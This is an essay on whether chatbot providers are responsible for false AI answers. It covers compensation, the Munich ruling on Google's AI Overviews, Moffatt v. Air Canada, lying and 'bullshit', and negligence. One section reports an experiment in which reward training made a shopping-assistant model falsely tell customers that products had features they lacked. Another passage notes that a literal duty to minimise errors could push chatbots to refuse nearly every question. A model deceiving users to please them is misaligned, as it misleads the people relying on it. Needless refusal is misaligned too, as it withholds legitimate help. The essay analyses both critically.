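Even a provider that does all this will harm somebody. In Endörfer's version of the story, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million risk of being injured by falling debris, so about ten will be injured. One of them, Jeb, loses his left arm. Society could pay each victim $500,000 after the injury, or pay everyone 50 cents beforehand and nothing later. Both plans cost about $5 million and have an expected value of 50 cents per person, so a strictly ex ante view has no reason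 to prefer either. Endörfer objects that it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that his 50 cents settled the matter.

Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a larger payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. That would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, and whoever had to pay it could reasonably object. Endörfer notes that contractualism considers each payer's share, not the total, but the shares here would probably be large. The main objection still stands, because Jeb seems to have a claim for his lost arm, whatever he would have accepted beforehand.

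Free access to a chatbot is a little like the 50 cents. A provider might argue that everyone gets a useful service in return for bearing a small risk. But Wolf River says it lost a $150,000 contract, and free searches are poor compensation for that loss.

Someone can owe compensation without having done wrong. Even if an airline inspected every plane with great care, Jeb would still have a claim. Lawyers call a legal duty to pay without fault strict liability, and they disagree about how far it should extend. In *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, Steel (2025) finds cogent arguments for some strict liability in the book under discussion, but thinks its argument from fairness needs refinement. Whatever the law should be, the basic moral idea is plausible for chatbots. If nobody compensates Wolf River, that firm alone bears a loss caused by a system that benefits the provider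 and its users.

Paying afterwards does not make every risk acceptable. Endörfer rejects a rule that would let people point a six-chambered gun loaded with five rounds at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they paid for any injury. A provider that left out a cheap check because settlements cost less would have a similarly poor defense. Money also cannot compensate someone for being killed, so if some errors are fatal, an ex post contractualist would want evidence that the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. Compensation is also difficult in practice, because a firm may never learn that a false answer drove a customer away.

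Compensation would also test whether the benefits outweigh the harms. At one serious harm per million answers and $500,000 per harm, compensation would cost 50 cents an answer, which is a lot for a service that many people use for free. At $5,000 per harm, it would cost half a cent. If the answers are worth less than the cost of compensation to the people who receive them, the provider can't justify the harms by the benefits.

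## Whose assertion a chatbot's answer is

A company can owe compensation without having said anything, as an airline does when one of its planes drops debris on a farmer. Premise 3 of the argument for a moral difference adds that a chatbot's answers invite people to rely on them. People usually invite such reliance by asserting something, which means putting it forward as true and taking responsibility for its truth. If providers assert what their chatbots write, then Google told its users that Minnesota had sued Wolf River, but if nobody asserts it, Google merely supplied a machine whose output some people took too seriously.

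### What a speaker takes on

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a single rule defines assertion: assert only what you know. Part of his evidence comes from lotteries. Suppose a friend holds one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place but neither of you has heard the result. You can be almost certain her ticket lost. Yet if you tell her flatly that it did, and she learns you were only going by the odds, she can fairly complain that you didn't know.

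A provider whose only ground for an answer is that 98% of its answers are true has much worse odds of being right than someone who says a lottery ticket will lose, so Williamson's rule looks harsh on chatbots. But people also gain knowledge from instruments that sometimes fail. Someone who reads a good thermometer normally knows the temperature, because the reading depends on it. A chatbot's answer that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* has a similar link to the facts, since the training text would have contained another name if another person had written the book. The three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday had no such link. If the model had given the right date by luck, anyone who asserted it on that basis would still have broken the rule.

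In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom describes assertion as a commitment to defend a claim if somebody challenges it. The speaker also licenses others to repeat the claim, and they can refer any challenge back to the speaker. A homeowner who told a neighbor about the lawsuit against Wolf River could have referred the neighbor to Google. Google's Overview cited the Attorney General's press release, but the release never mentions the firm, so nobody answers for the claim unless Google does.

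In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran compares telling people something to giving them an assurance. A photograph of wet streets is evidence that it rained, whatever the photographer meant by taking it. A friend who tells you that it rained gives you her word, and part of your reason to believe her is that she has accepted responsibility for being right. If a chatbot's answer is more like the photograph, users have only evidence and must judge for themselves how good it is.

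Moran's account explains a user's grievance better than it explains Wolf River's. The firm lost business because other people accepted what looked like an assurance about it.

Brandom's account suits companies best. It is often unclear whether a company knows or believes something, particularly when none of its employees has considered the matter. But a company can commit itself to a claim and keep that commitment by defending the claim or withdrawing it.

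### Spokespeople, timetables and parrots

The speaker of a chatbot's answer could be the system itself, the provider speaking through the system, or the user who repeats the answer, or there could be no speaker.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn conclude in *AI Assertion* (2025) that today's language models do not make assertions. They set two requirements for assertion. The output must have the function of describing the world, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction the speaker. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement because it has learned only to continue text. Further training for correctness may give the output a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that such models still fail the second. A provider can retrain a model that gives bad answers, but that seems closer to repairing a machine than to holding a speaker to account.

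Even if they are right, the parrot's owner can still be at fault. Suppose a grocer hangs the cage by the door, knowing what the parrot says about the butcher and that some customers believe it. The parrot has asserted nothing, and perhaps the grocer hasn't either, but the grocer has wronged the butcher. So a provider cannot escape responsibility for a false accusation just by showing that no one asserted it.

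Other philosophers are more willing to count machines as speakers. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that machines can perform speech acts under certain conditions, though they think machines typically speak on behalf of the people who made them. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne reject that proxy view in *Chatting with Bots*. They classify what chatbots say as "proto-assertion", a category they develop by considering how children come to make assertions.

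When a small child tells the neighbors that one of them is a thief, people expect a parent to put it right. A chatbot is even less able than a child to investigate a complaint or compensate a solar company, so somebody else has to do these things, whether or not we call the system a speaker.

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel argued that programs that generate original messages already do much of what a speaker does, but that this leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for the messages. His solution is "proxy speech", in which law or convention assigns the responsibility to someone other than the program. On this view, a court that attributes an answer to Google is partly deciding who is responsible, and it needs to give good reasons for that decision.

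A company's spokesperson is the familiar kind of proxy. When she tells reporters that a factory will stay open, the company has said so, even if its directors never heard her say it. A company can also assert something without anyone speaking. If a railway's printed timetable lists the 9:14 train as leaving at 9:41, the railway has misinformed everyone who reads it and is responsible for the error.

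In both examples a person could consider the statement before it was made, which is rarely true of a chatbot's answer. An electronic departure board is a closer match. It calculates delays from the positions of the trains, so no employee has approved the message that the 9:14 is seven minutes late. Passengers still rightly treat the message as the railway's assertion, because the railway has vouched for the method and displays its results for people to act on.

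A known error rate makes it harder for a provider to deny that its chatbot's answers are its own, even if the provider says that it has never vouched for the chatbot and that it warns users about mistakes. Companies do sometimes disown a spokesperson who makes things up. But a company that knows its spokesperson invents one statement in fifty, and keeps sending her to brief reporters, can hardly disown the inventions one by one.

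The proxy view also has trouble with the range of things chatbots write. If a student asks for one speech in favor of nuclear power and another against it, the provider is surely not asserting both. The view works best for a chatbot that answers questions about its deployer's own business, such as an airline's fares. It also works well for a search summary, which answers a factual question on a page the provider designed. A general chatbot that drafts text to order is often more like a pen, although it can answer a plain factual question in much the same way as a search engine.

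When a chatbot works like a pen, the user who publishes the text is the obvious speaker. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* signed the brief and so asserted that the six invented decisions existed. But the customer who cancelled a contract with Wolf River asserted nothing, and the accusation could harm the company without anyone repeating it. When a user repeats a falsehood, there may be two speakers, as when a reader passes on a newspaper's mistake.

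### Google and the two Munich publishers

The Munich Regional Court had to choose among these candidates on May 28, 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, LG München I (2026). This is the German ruling that led Boyd to compare Google to a friend who gives wrong directions. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

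When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". On January 20, 2026, a search for both terms produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. It included accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions they did not know about, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names and web addresses to avoid identification. Six days later, another Overview included the further accusation that the firm billed people for things like "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never happened.

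The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source in both Overviews, a law firm's warning about a different business, mentioned neither publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies named in the Overviews.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 the search still produced an Overview with similar main points. Google asked for more information on February 24. At some point the Overviews changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

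Under German law, a court can order someone to stop causing an unlawful interference with another's rights, even if they were not at fault. The courts distinguish direct interferers from indirect ones. Search engines have long counted as indirect, and have had to act only once somebody alerted them to an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, arguing that it had only displayed other people's information.

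The court held that Google was a direct interferer because the Overview was Google's own statement. The Overview had its own wording and structure. It answered the question with "Yes", sorted the allegations under headings such as "Typical scams" and advised readers what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court gave the most weight to the fact that the Overview contained claims found in none of the search results, so no one else could have been their author.

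Google relied on a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That decision excused search engines from checking pages before listing them, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and because their operators have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. LG München I found that neither reason applied to an Overview. It reasoned that people can do without the summary, since lists of links already make the web manageable, and that Google could check the summary without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it was based on.

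Google could not rely on a 2013 decision about autocomplete either, because autocomplete only suggests a question and the Overview had answered one. The court also noted that the publishers could not sue the operators of the linked sites, who had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it reasoned, anyone harmed by a falsehood that took some work to expose would have no adequate remedy. The court left open whether a provider has to check a particular statement before anyone complains about it, because these publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the Overview with its sources.

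At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that people are normally liable for a statement even if the reader could disprove it with further research. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* traces this point to the "front-page reader" of German press law, who reads a headline without opening the newspaper. If the headline makes sense on its own, the publisher is liable for what it conveys to that reader. The Overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

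The court then remarked that Google's argument would undermine the feature itself, because Overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everyone regarded them as unreliable and checked each link. This strongly supports premise 3. Google offers to save people the trouble of reading the sources, so it cannot reasonably complain when they don't read them. An unreliable summary could still help someone decide which link to open first, but an Overview that begins with "Yes" and ends with advice on dealing with a swindler offers much more than that.

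Part of the judgment is in tension with the rest. The court classified the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions strongly, but the court gave this one less protection, partly because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. So Google had made a statement that nobody at Google believed. This is hard to understand if asserting something requires believing or knowing it, but it makes sense on Brandom's account, because Google can commit itself to a claim by publishing it.

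The court prohibited most of the statements and set a maximum fine of €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two points, including the statement that they worked with a certain debt collector. The court did not think that statement damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction and awards no damages. According to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, describing the errors as "specific and narrow". The *Germany* page of the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the injunction as in force.

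### Other German decisions

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected that Google's AI Overviews and its conversational "AI Mode" named the distributor's brands alongside cheap imitations and linked to the sellers. The court rejected the claim. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognizes the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also held that Google has no decisive influence on the text's content, which depends on what other people have published.

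The second point is weak. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answers are structured and displayed. The Berlin court was right that Google does not choose each answer, but a railway does not choose each message on its departure boards either, and those messages are still the railway's assertions.

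The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin case was a trademark dispute about whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and nobody would think that Google was the one selling the perfume. The law firm SKW Schwarz also points out in its *KI Flash* (2026) commentary that the Berlin texts largely stayed within the search results, whereas the Munich ones went beyond them, and concludes that the decisions are "not necessarily contradictory".

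Grünecker, another firm, prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could greatly expand liability and lead providers to suppress too much. One compromise would make providers answer only for what their systems add to the sources. That would cover both the Munich and Wolf River cases, but it would exempt too much. The AI Overview about microscopic bees repeated a real web page and left out only that the page was a joke. A newspaper that printed the story as fact would have asserted it, and Google seems to have done the same.

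In an earlier case, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, claimed on the social network X that the German campaigning association Campact received public money. Campact won a temporary injunction from the Hamburg Regional Court, dated September 23, 2025, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg* report. The claim appeared under Grok's own account, and Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* summary notes that the conversation was publicly accessible. In that respect, the claim was more like a newspaper item than an answer to one user.

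Thirteen days before that, the Frankfurt Regional Court had accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false Overview. The plastic surgeons who had sued over a summary about medical procedures lost, PPC Land reports, because the court found that the summary was not false when read as a whole. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm found a similar responsibility under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

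Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm decisions as converging. They point the same way, but the surgeons lost their case, and the Munich and Hamburg orders are preliminary. Vetrugno also leaves out Berlin. The Hamm appeal may allow the Federal Court of Justice to settle part of the matter.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to attribute its chatbot's answer to the chatbot rather than to itself. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not apply the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought his tickets, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

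British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

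Air Canada also pointed to the correct page, much as Google later pointed to its links. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Only the airline could settle what its fares were, which makes this an easier case than a search summary. A court in Hangzhou, by contrast, held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its provider.

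Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older program that picked from prepared answers. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way. If an employee had typed the wrong answer into a database, Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same sum.

### Authorship and tolerance of error

Neither the Munich court nor the Canadian tribunal asked how often the system was wrong. Google raised the matter publicly, saying in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". That may well be true, but it does not answer the publishers' complaint, which was about particular sentences.

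Suppose Google had removed every error it feasibly could, and the accusation against the publishers was the only false one in a billion Overviews. Google would then have tolerated no avoidable error, but on the Munich court's reasoning, the Overview would still have been Google's own statement, and the company would still have had to stop repeating it.

An ordinary search engine is the reverse case. Its operator knows that the listed pages contain an enormous number of falsehoods, and could exclude many of them at a cost. The operator probably tolerates far more error than the provider of a summary that gets 9% of test questions wrong. German courts still treat the operator more leniently, because other people wrote the pages. So authorship rather than tolerance of error explains why the Munich court held Google to a stricter standard for its Overviews than for its links.

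Tolerance of error still matters to blame, which the Munich court did not have to assess because an order to stop requires no fault. Even a careful newspaper that makes an honest mistake can receive such an order. Authorship determines who has to defend or withdraw a statement, but how much blame the author deserves depends on the care taken in making it. The court did make some findings relevant to care, noting that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources, had not done so even after the complaint, and had not shown that it had checked the allegations in any way. In Moffatt's case the tribunal had to decide both authorship and care. It found that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's, and then that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate.

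Premise 3 therefore holds for search summaries and for chatbots that answer questions about their deployer's business, but not for much of what a general chatbot drafts on request. It supports the argument's conclusion less than it seemed to because, given the parity objection, it distinguishes a provider from a search engine that lists links but not from a publisher.

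## Lying, misleading and indifference to truth

If an AI Overview is Google's own statement, as the Munich court held, a false Overview may be a wrong of speech as well as a risk that turned out badly. People commit wrongs of speech when they lie, deliberately mislead, or perhaps speak without caring whether what they say is true. These wrongs depend mostly on the speaker's beliefs and aims, so a provider's error rate alone is not enough to show that it has committed one.

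### Lying and misleading

On the traditional definition, a person lies when she states something she believes is false and intends someone else to believe it. A homeowner who repeats the false claim about Wolf River because she read it on Google and believed it is not lying. An installer who makes up a story that the state has sued a competitor is lying even if, unknown to him, the state did sue that morning.

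A chatbot's ordinary false answer meets neither condition. Nobody at Google had considered the claim about Wolf River when it first appeared, so nobody there believed it was false or was trying to make anyone believe something false. It is no more plausible that the model lied. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, nothing suggested that it had stored the right date and was hiding it. The phrase "producing falsehoods knowingly" in premise 4 of the argument for a moral difference sounds like a description of lying, and the premise probably gets some of its appeal from that. But the provider usually doesn't know, as a liar does, that the particular answer is false.

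Some philosophers think people can lie without intending to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a dean who knows that a student cheated but never punishes anyone who hasn't confessed. The student therefore denies cheating. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him, yet his denial seems to be a lie. If lying only requires asserting what one believes to be false, a provider comes closer to lying after it receives a complaint. Once Google's staff knew that Minnesota had not sued Wolf River, any further Overview claiming that it had was, by the Munich court's reasoning, a statement by Google that people at Google knew to be false. But "lie" seems the wrong word when the people who know the truth don't help compose the statement. It is more accurate to say that Google failed to stop a falsehood, which can be just as serious.

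People can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him in good health the day before but knows he has since been killed, and truthfully replies that he looked well yesterday. Saul argues that deceiving someone with true words is usually no better than lying.

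Unlike lying, misleading can happen by accident, which is how the Overview misled Wolf River's customers. Google would have misled them deliberately only if it had wanted them to believe something false about the firm.

A provider could more plausibly mislead users about how an answer came about. The four links beside the Wolf River claim suggested that the claim came from those pages. If a provider knows that its links often don't support the text and shows them mainly to make the text look researched, it deliberately misleads its users, even when the answer is true. But links also help users check an answer, so a provider can have an honest reason for showing them.

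### Frankfurt's bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a popular book in 2005, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that someone can bullshit without believing that what they say is false. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. A bullshitter does deceive people about one thing, which Frankfurt calls "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). In Fisher's example, the politician wants the townspeople to think he is telling them what he sincerely believes.

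The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" bullshit if it is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" bullshit if it is not.

In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, meaning text produced with indifference to its truth. If the program has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If its design gives it something like intentions, they argue, its aim is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, and a convincing falsehood serves that aim as well as a fact does. They don't think ChatGPT's many correct answers refute the charge, because good bullshit usually contains some truth. They are more tentative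 about hard bullshit, which involves trying to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, but suggest that a program built to sound like someone with beliefs may mislead users in this way.

In Scientific American, the three add that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". If so, its statement that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* is as much bullshit as an invented birthday, and a provider that eliminated every error would still be offering a bullshit machine. The charge therefore has little bearing on whether a provider tolerates too much error.

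### Systems that check and systems trained to be right

Fisher doubts that Frankfurt's account applies directly to a machine. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet, and a model without intentions may not be saying anything either. If it isn't, it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not mention mental states, in which "mindless bullshitting" is answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

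A chatbot can stop inventing events. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, although Fisher knew of no such incident. ChatGPT produced a story set in the summer of 1992 that included photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an event. Other users apparently still got invented versions, so the change may have been luck. But providers can build in checks, such as comparing a draft with reference texts before the user sees it or passing calculations to separate mathematical software.

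On Fisher's definition, neither the check nor the sources need to be good. People who believe a bad newspaper and repeat what it says are mistaken, but they aren't bullshitting. A provider can therefore avoid the charge of bullshitting with a weak check. The Overview was mindless bullshit if no program compared the Wolf River claim with the cited pages, but not if a program compared them and missed the discrepancy, even though the firm would have lost the same contract in either case.

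Wachter and colleagues reply instead that Frankfurt's description suits a model trained only to predict text. They think finished chatbots are not wholly indifferent to truth, because providers train and restrict them partly for accuracy. This seems right about the provider, whatever we conclude about the model, since a company that measures its error rate and pays to reduce it cares about the truth to some extent.

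However, a developer who trains a model to do well on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized still prefers truth to falsehood, but does not care whether the model gives a false answer or no answer. This is a milder fault than the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described.

### Training a model to please

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference to truth in *Machine Bullshit*. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether the model asserts it.

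Suppose a model gives two statements a 90% chance of being true and two others a 10% chance. If it asserts the likely pair and denies the unlikely pair, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is again 0, because a liar also keeps track of the truth. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, which indicates complete indifference to the truth. An honest mistake scores low because the model asserts what its own estimate supports. The index is undefined for a model that asserts everything, which is awkward because a salesman who answers yes to every question is a clear example of a bullshitter.

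In the paper's most striking experiment, which does not depend on the index, a model played a shopping assistant whose customer wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the matter open. Liang and colleagues compared the model's claims before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly. The training here aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

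| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | Claimed it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training made the model much less likely to tell the customer which products had the feature, even though its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify them.

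The experiment used Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, and commercial providers train for other goals besides immediate satisfaction. The results therefore don't establish how often today's chatbots behave like this, but they do show that a developer can make a model much less truthful by choosing the wrong reward.

The charge of bullshit therefore fits the developer better than the model. Liang and colleagues treat the model as an agent with goals and beliefs of a kind, but they report that Bergstrom and Ogbunu define chatbot bullshit by the designers' intent. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a system is already bullshitting if its reward function is indifferent to truth, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter", but somebody chose that reward function. If a company trained a chatbot only to please users, never tested whether its answers were true and sold it as a source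 of information, Frankfurt's description would fit the company well. It would not fit a company that trained for accuracy and tested the results, even if that company left in some errors it should have removed.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater warn in Scientific American that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and users. Calling the program a bullshitter can have the same effect, unless we also ask who built it that way.

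### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues offer "careless speech" as a more suitable charge. An answer to a factual question is careless, in their sense, if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it has at least one of several defects. It may contain an error or an invented fact, leave out vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, cite a source that doesn't support it, or rely on one school of thought where there are several. A true answer can therefore be careless. The carelessness is the provider's rather than the model's, because the provider's decisions produced the answer.

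In one example from December 2023, they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, though he never had been. Bing invented a scandal and linked to a Financial Times article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, whose stories it had apparently merged.

That error is easy to expose, but Wachter and colleagues worry more about small ones that only an expert would notice. They fear these errors will enter Wikipedia and other trusted sources, and then the training text of later models. When they asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, for example, it wrote English with a comic accent. A volunteer who did not speak the language had earlier filled much of the Scots Wikipedia with similar text. This harm is gradual and has no single victim, unlike Wolf River's loss. Wachter and colleagues leave cases like Wolf River's to existing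 defamation law.

They searched European law for a duty to tell the truth and found only scattered duties, such as those on advertisers and scientists. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects even incorrect statements as free expression. They therefore propose a new legal duty for providers to minimize careless speech. Providers would have to bring their models closer to reliable and varied sources, report publicly on how they did this, and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics.

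One objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues agree that no company or government should have that power alone, so the duty they propose concerns how providers establish and justify claims. But they accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether a given answer is careless. A regulator could easily judge an invented indictment, but would have much more trouble judging whether an answer about the causes of the First World War represents the views of enough historians. A government with the power to punish untrue answers could also press providers to suppress unwelcome true ones. In the United States, such a duty would probably face a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Requiring providers to test their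 systems and publish the results would be less open to abuse than requiring their answers to be right.

The duty might also make chatbots too cautious. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that a model that refuses to discuss genocide or violence against an ethnic group could help erase those events from history.

A duty to "minimize" careless speech also needs a limit. Wachter and colleagues believe that language models, as currently designed, inevitably produce some careless speech, so they cannot sensibly demand that providers eliminate it. Yet a provider that took "minimize" literally would have its chatbot refuse nearly every question. A workable duty has to specify how much a provider must give up to prevent an error, which is a question about reasonable risk. So although careless speech sounds like a wrong of speech, the provider's fault is much the same as that of a builder who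 doesn't buy safety harnesses for the workers.

### What companies say about their own accuracy

A company can lie about its product whether or not the product has beliefs or intentions. If tests show that 2% of a chatbot's answers are false, and a manager who has seen the results tells customers that the figure is 0.1%, the manager has lied in the ordinary sense, and so has the company, because the manager speaks for it.

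In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton's office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company paid no penalty but agreed to explain in its marketing what such figures mean and how it calculates them. The settlement does not establish that anyone at Pieces lied, because lying depends on what its managers believed.

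Even a correct figure of this kind could mislead. Suppose a program makes a severe error in one of every 200,000 summaries and a lesser error in one of every 50. Its maker can truthfully advertise fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. But a nurse who takes this for the overall error rate will think the program at least 2,000 times more reliable than it is. Liang and colleagues call this use of true statements "paltering", and Saul thinks this kind of deception is usually no better than lying.

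Such a low error rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. (If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none.) At five minutes a summary, the checking would take 25,000 hours. A company that advertised such a rate after checking a few thousand summaries might not be lying, since its managers might believe the figure. But if they chose the figure to impress buyers and didn't care whether it was true, they would be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

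The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has pursued similar claims. In 2025, it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000. The FTC also acted that year against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, little better than chance. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so these orders do not show that either company lied.

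A modest statement can mislead too. "AI responses may include mistakes" is true of a chatbot that wrongly answers three in ten questions about small firms' lawsuits, but most readers would take "may" to mean that mistakes are much rarer.

Tolerating error, when it is wrong, is therefore wrong because of the risk it creates, and a provider commits a further wrong if it misrepresents how much error it tolerates. A provider that publishes a high error rate but fails to run an affordable check deceives nobody, but it still exposes firms like Wolf River to a danger it should have removed. A provider that does everything feasible to reduce errors but advertises half its true error rate lies to its customers, even though its tolerance of error is blameless. The two wrongs can also compound, because customers who believe an exaggerated claim of accuracy are less likely to check an accusation, which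 increases the risk to a firm that may never have seen the advertisement.

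## Reasonable care

Courts decide how much people must give up to prevent harm by asking whether the defendant took reasonable care. They have long applied this test in cases about barges, cars and building sites, and in 2025 a court in Georgia and another in Hangzhou applied it to chatbots.

### The elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. A cyclist injured by a driver who was looking at his phone can prove all four. If the driver hits nobody, he has been just as careless but owes nothing, because he has caused no harm.

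Proving causation can be a serious obstacle for victims of a chatbot's falsehoods. Suppose a provider left out an affordable check that would have caught half of its chatbot's harmful falsehoods. Each victim has to show that the check would probably have caught the particular falsehood that harmed them, which means a chance of more than 50%. Because the chance was only 50%, every victim could lose, even though the check would have spared half of them. A victim might still prove causation by running the missing check on a saved copy of the answer, if there is one.

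The provider's blame doesn't depend on solving this puzzle, because its decision to leave out the check was equally careless whichever victims the check would have protected.

### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. In January 1944, a tug's crew was adjusting the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor when several broke loose. The barge *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge sank with a cargo of US government flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have noticed the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water.

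Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. Under his test, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss the accident would cause, *L*. The harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

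Suppose a chatbot produces ten seriously harmful falsehoods in every million answers, and each causes an average loss of $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 per million answers, or 20 cents an answer. A check that halves the number of these falsehoods prevents an expected loss of 10 cents an answer, so the provider should add it if it costs less than that.

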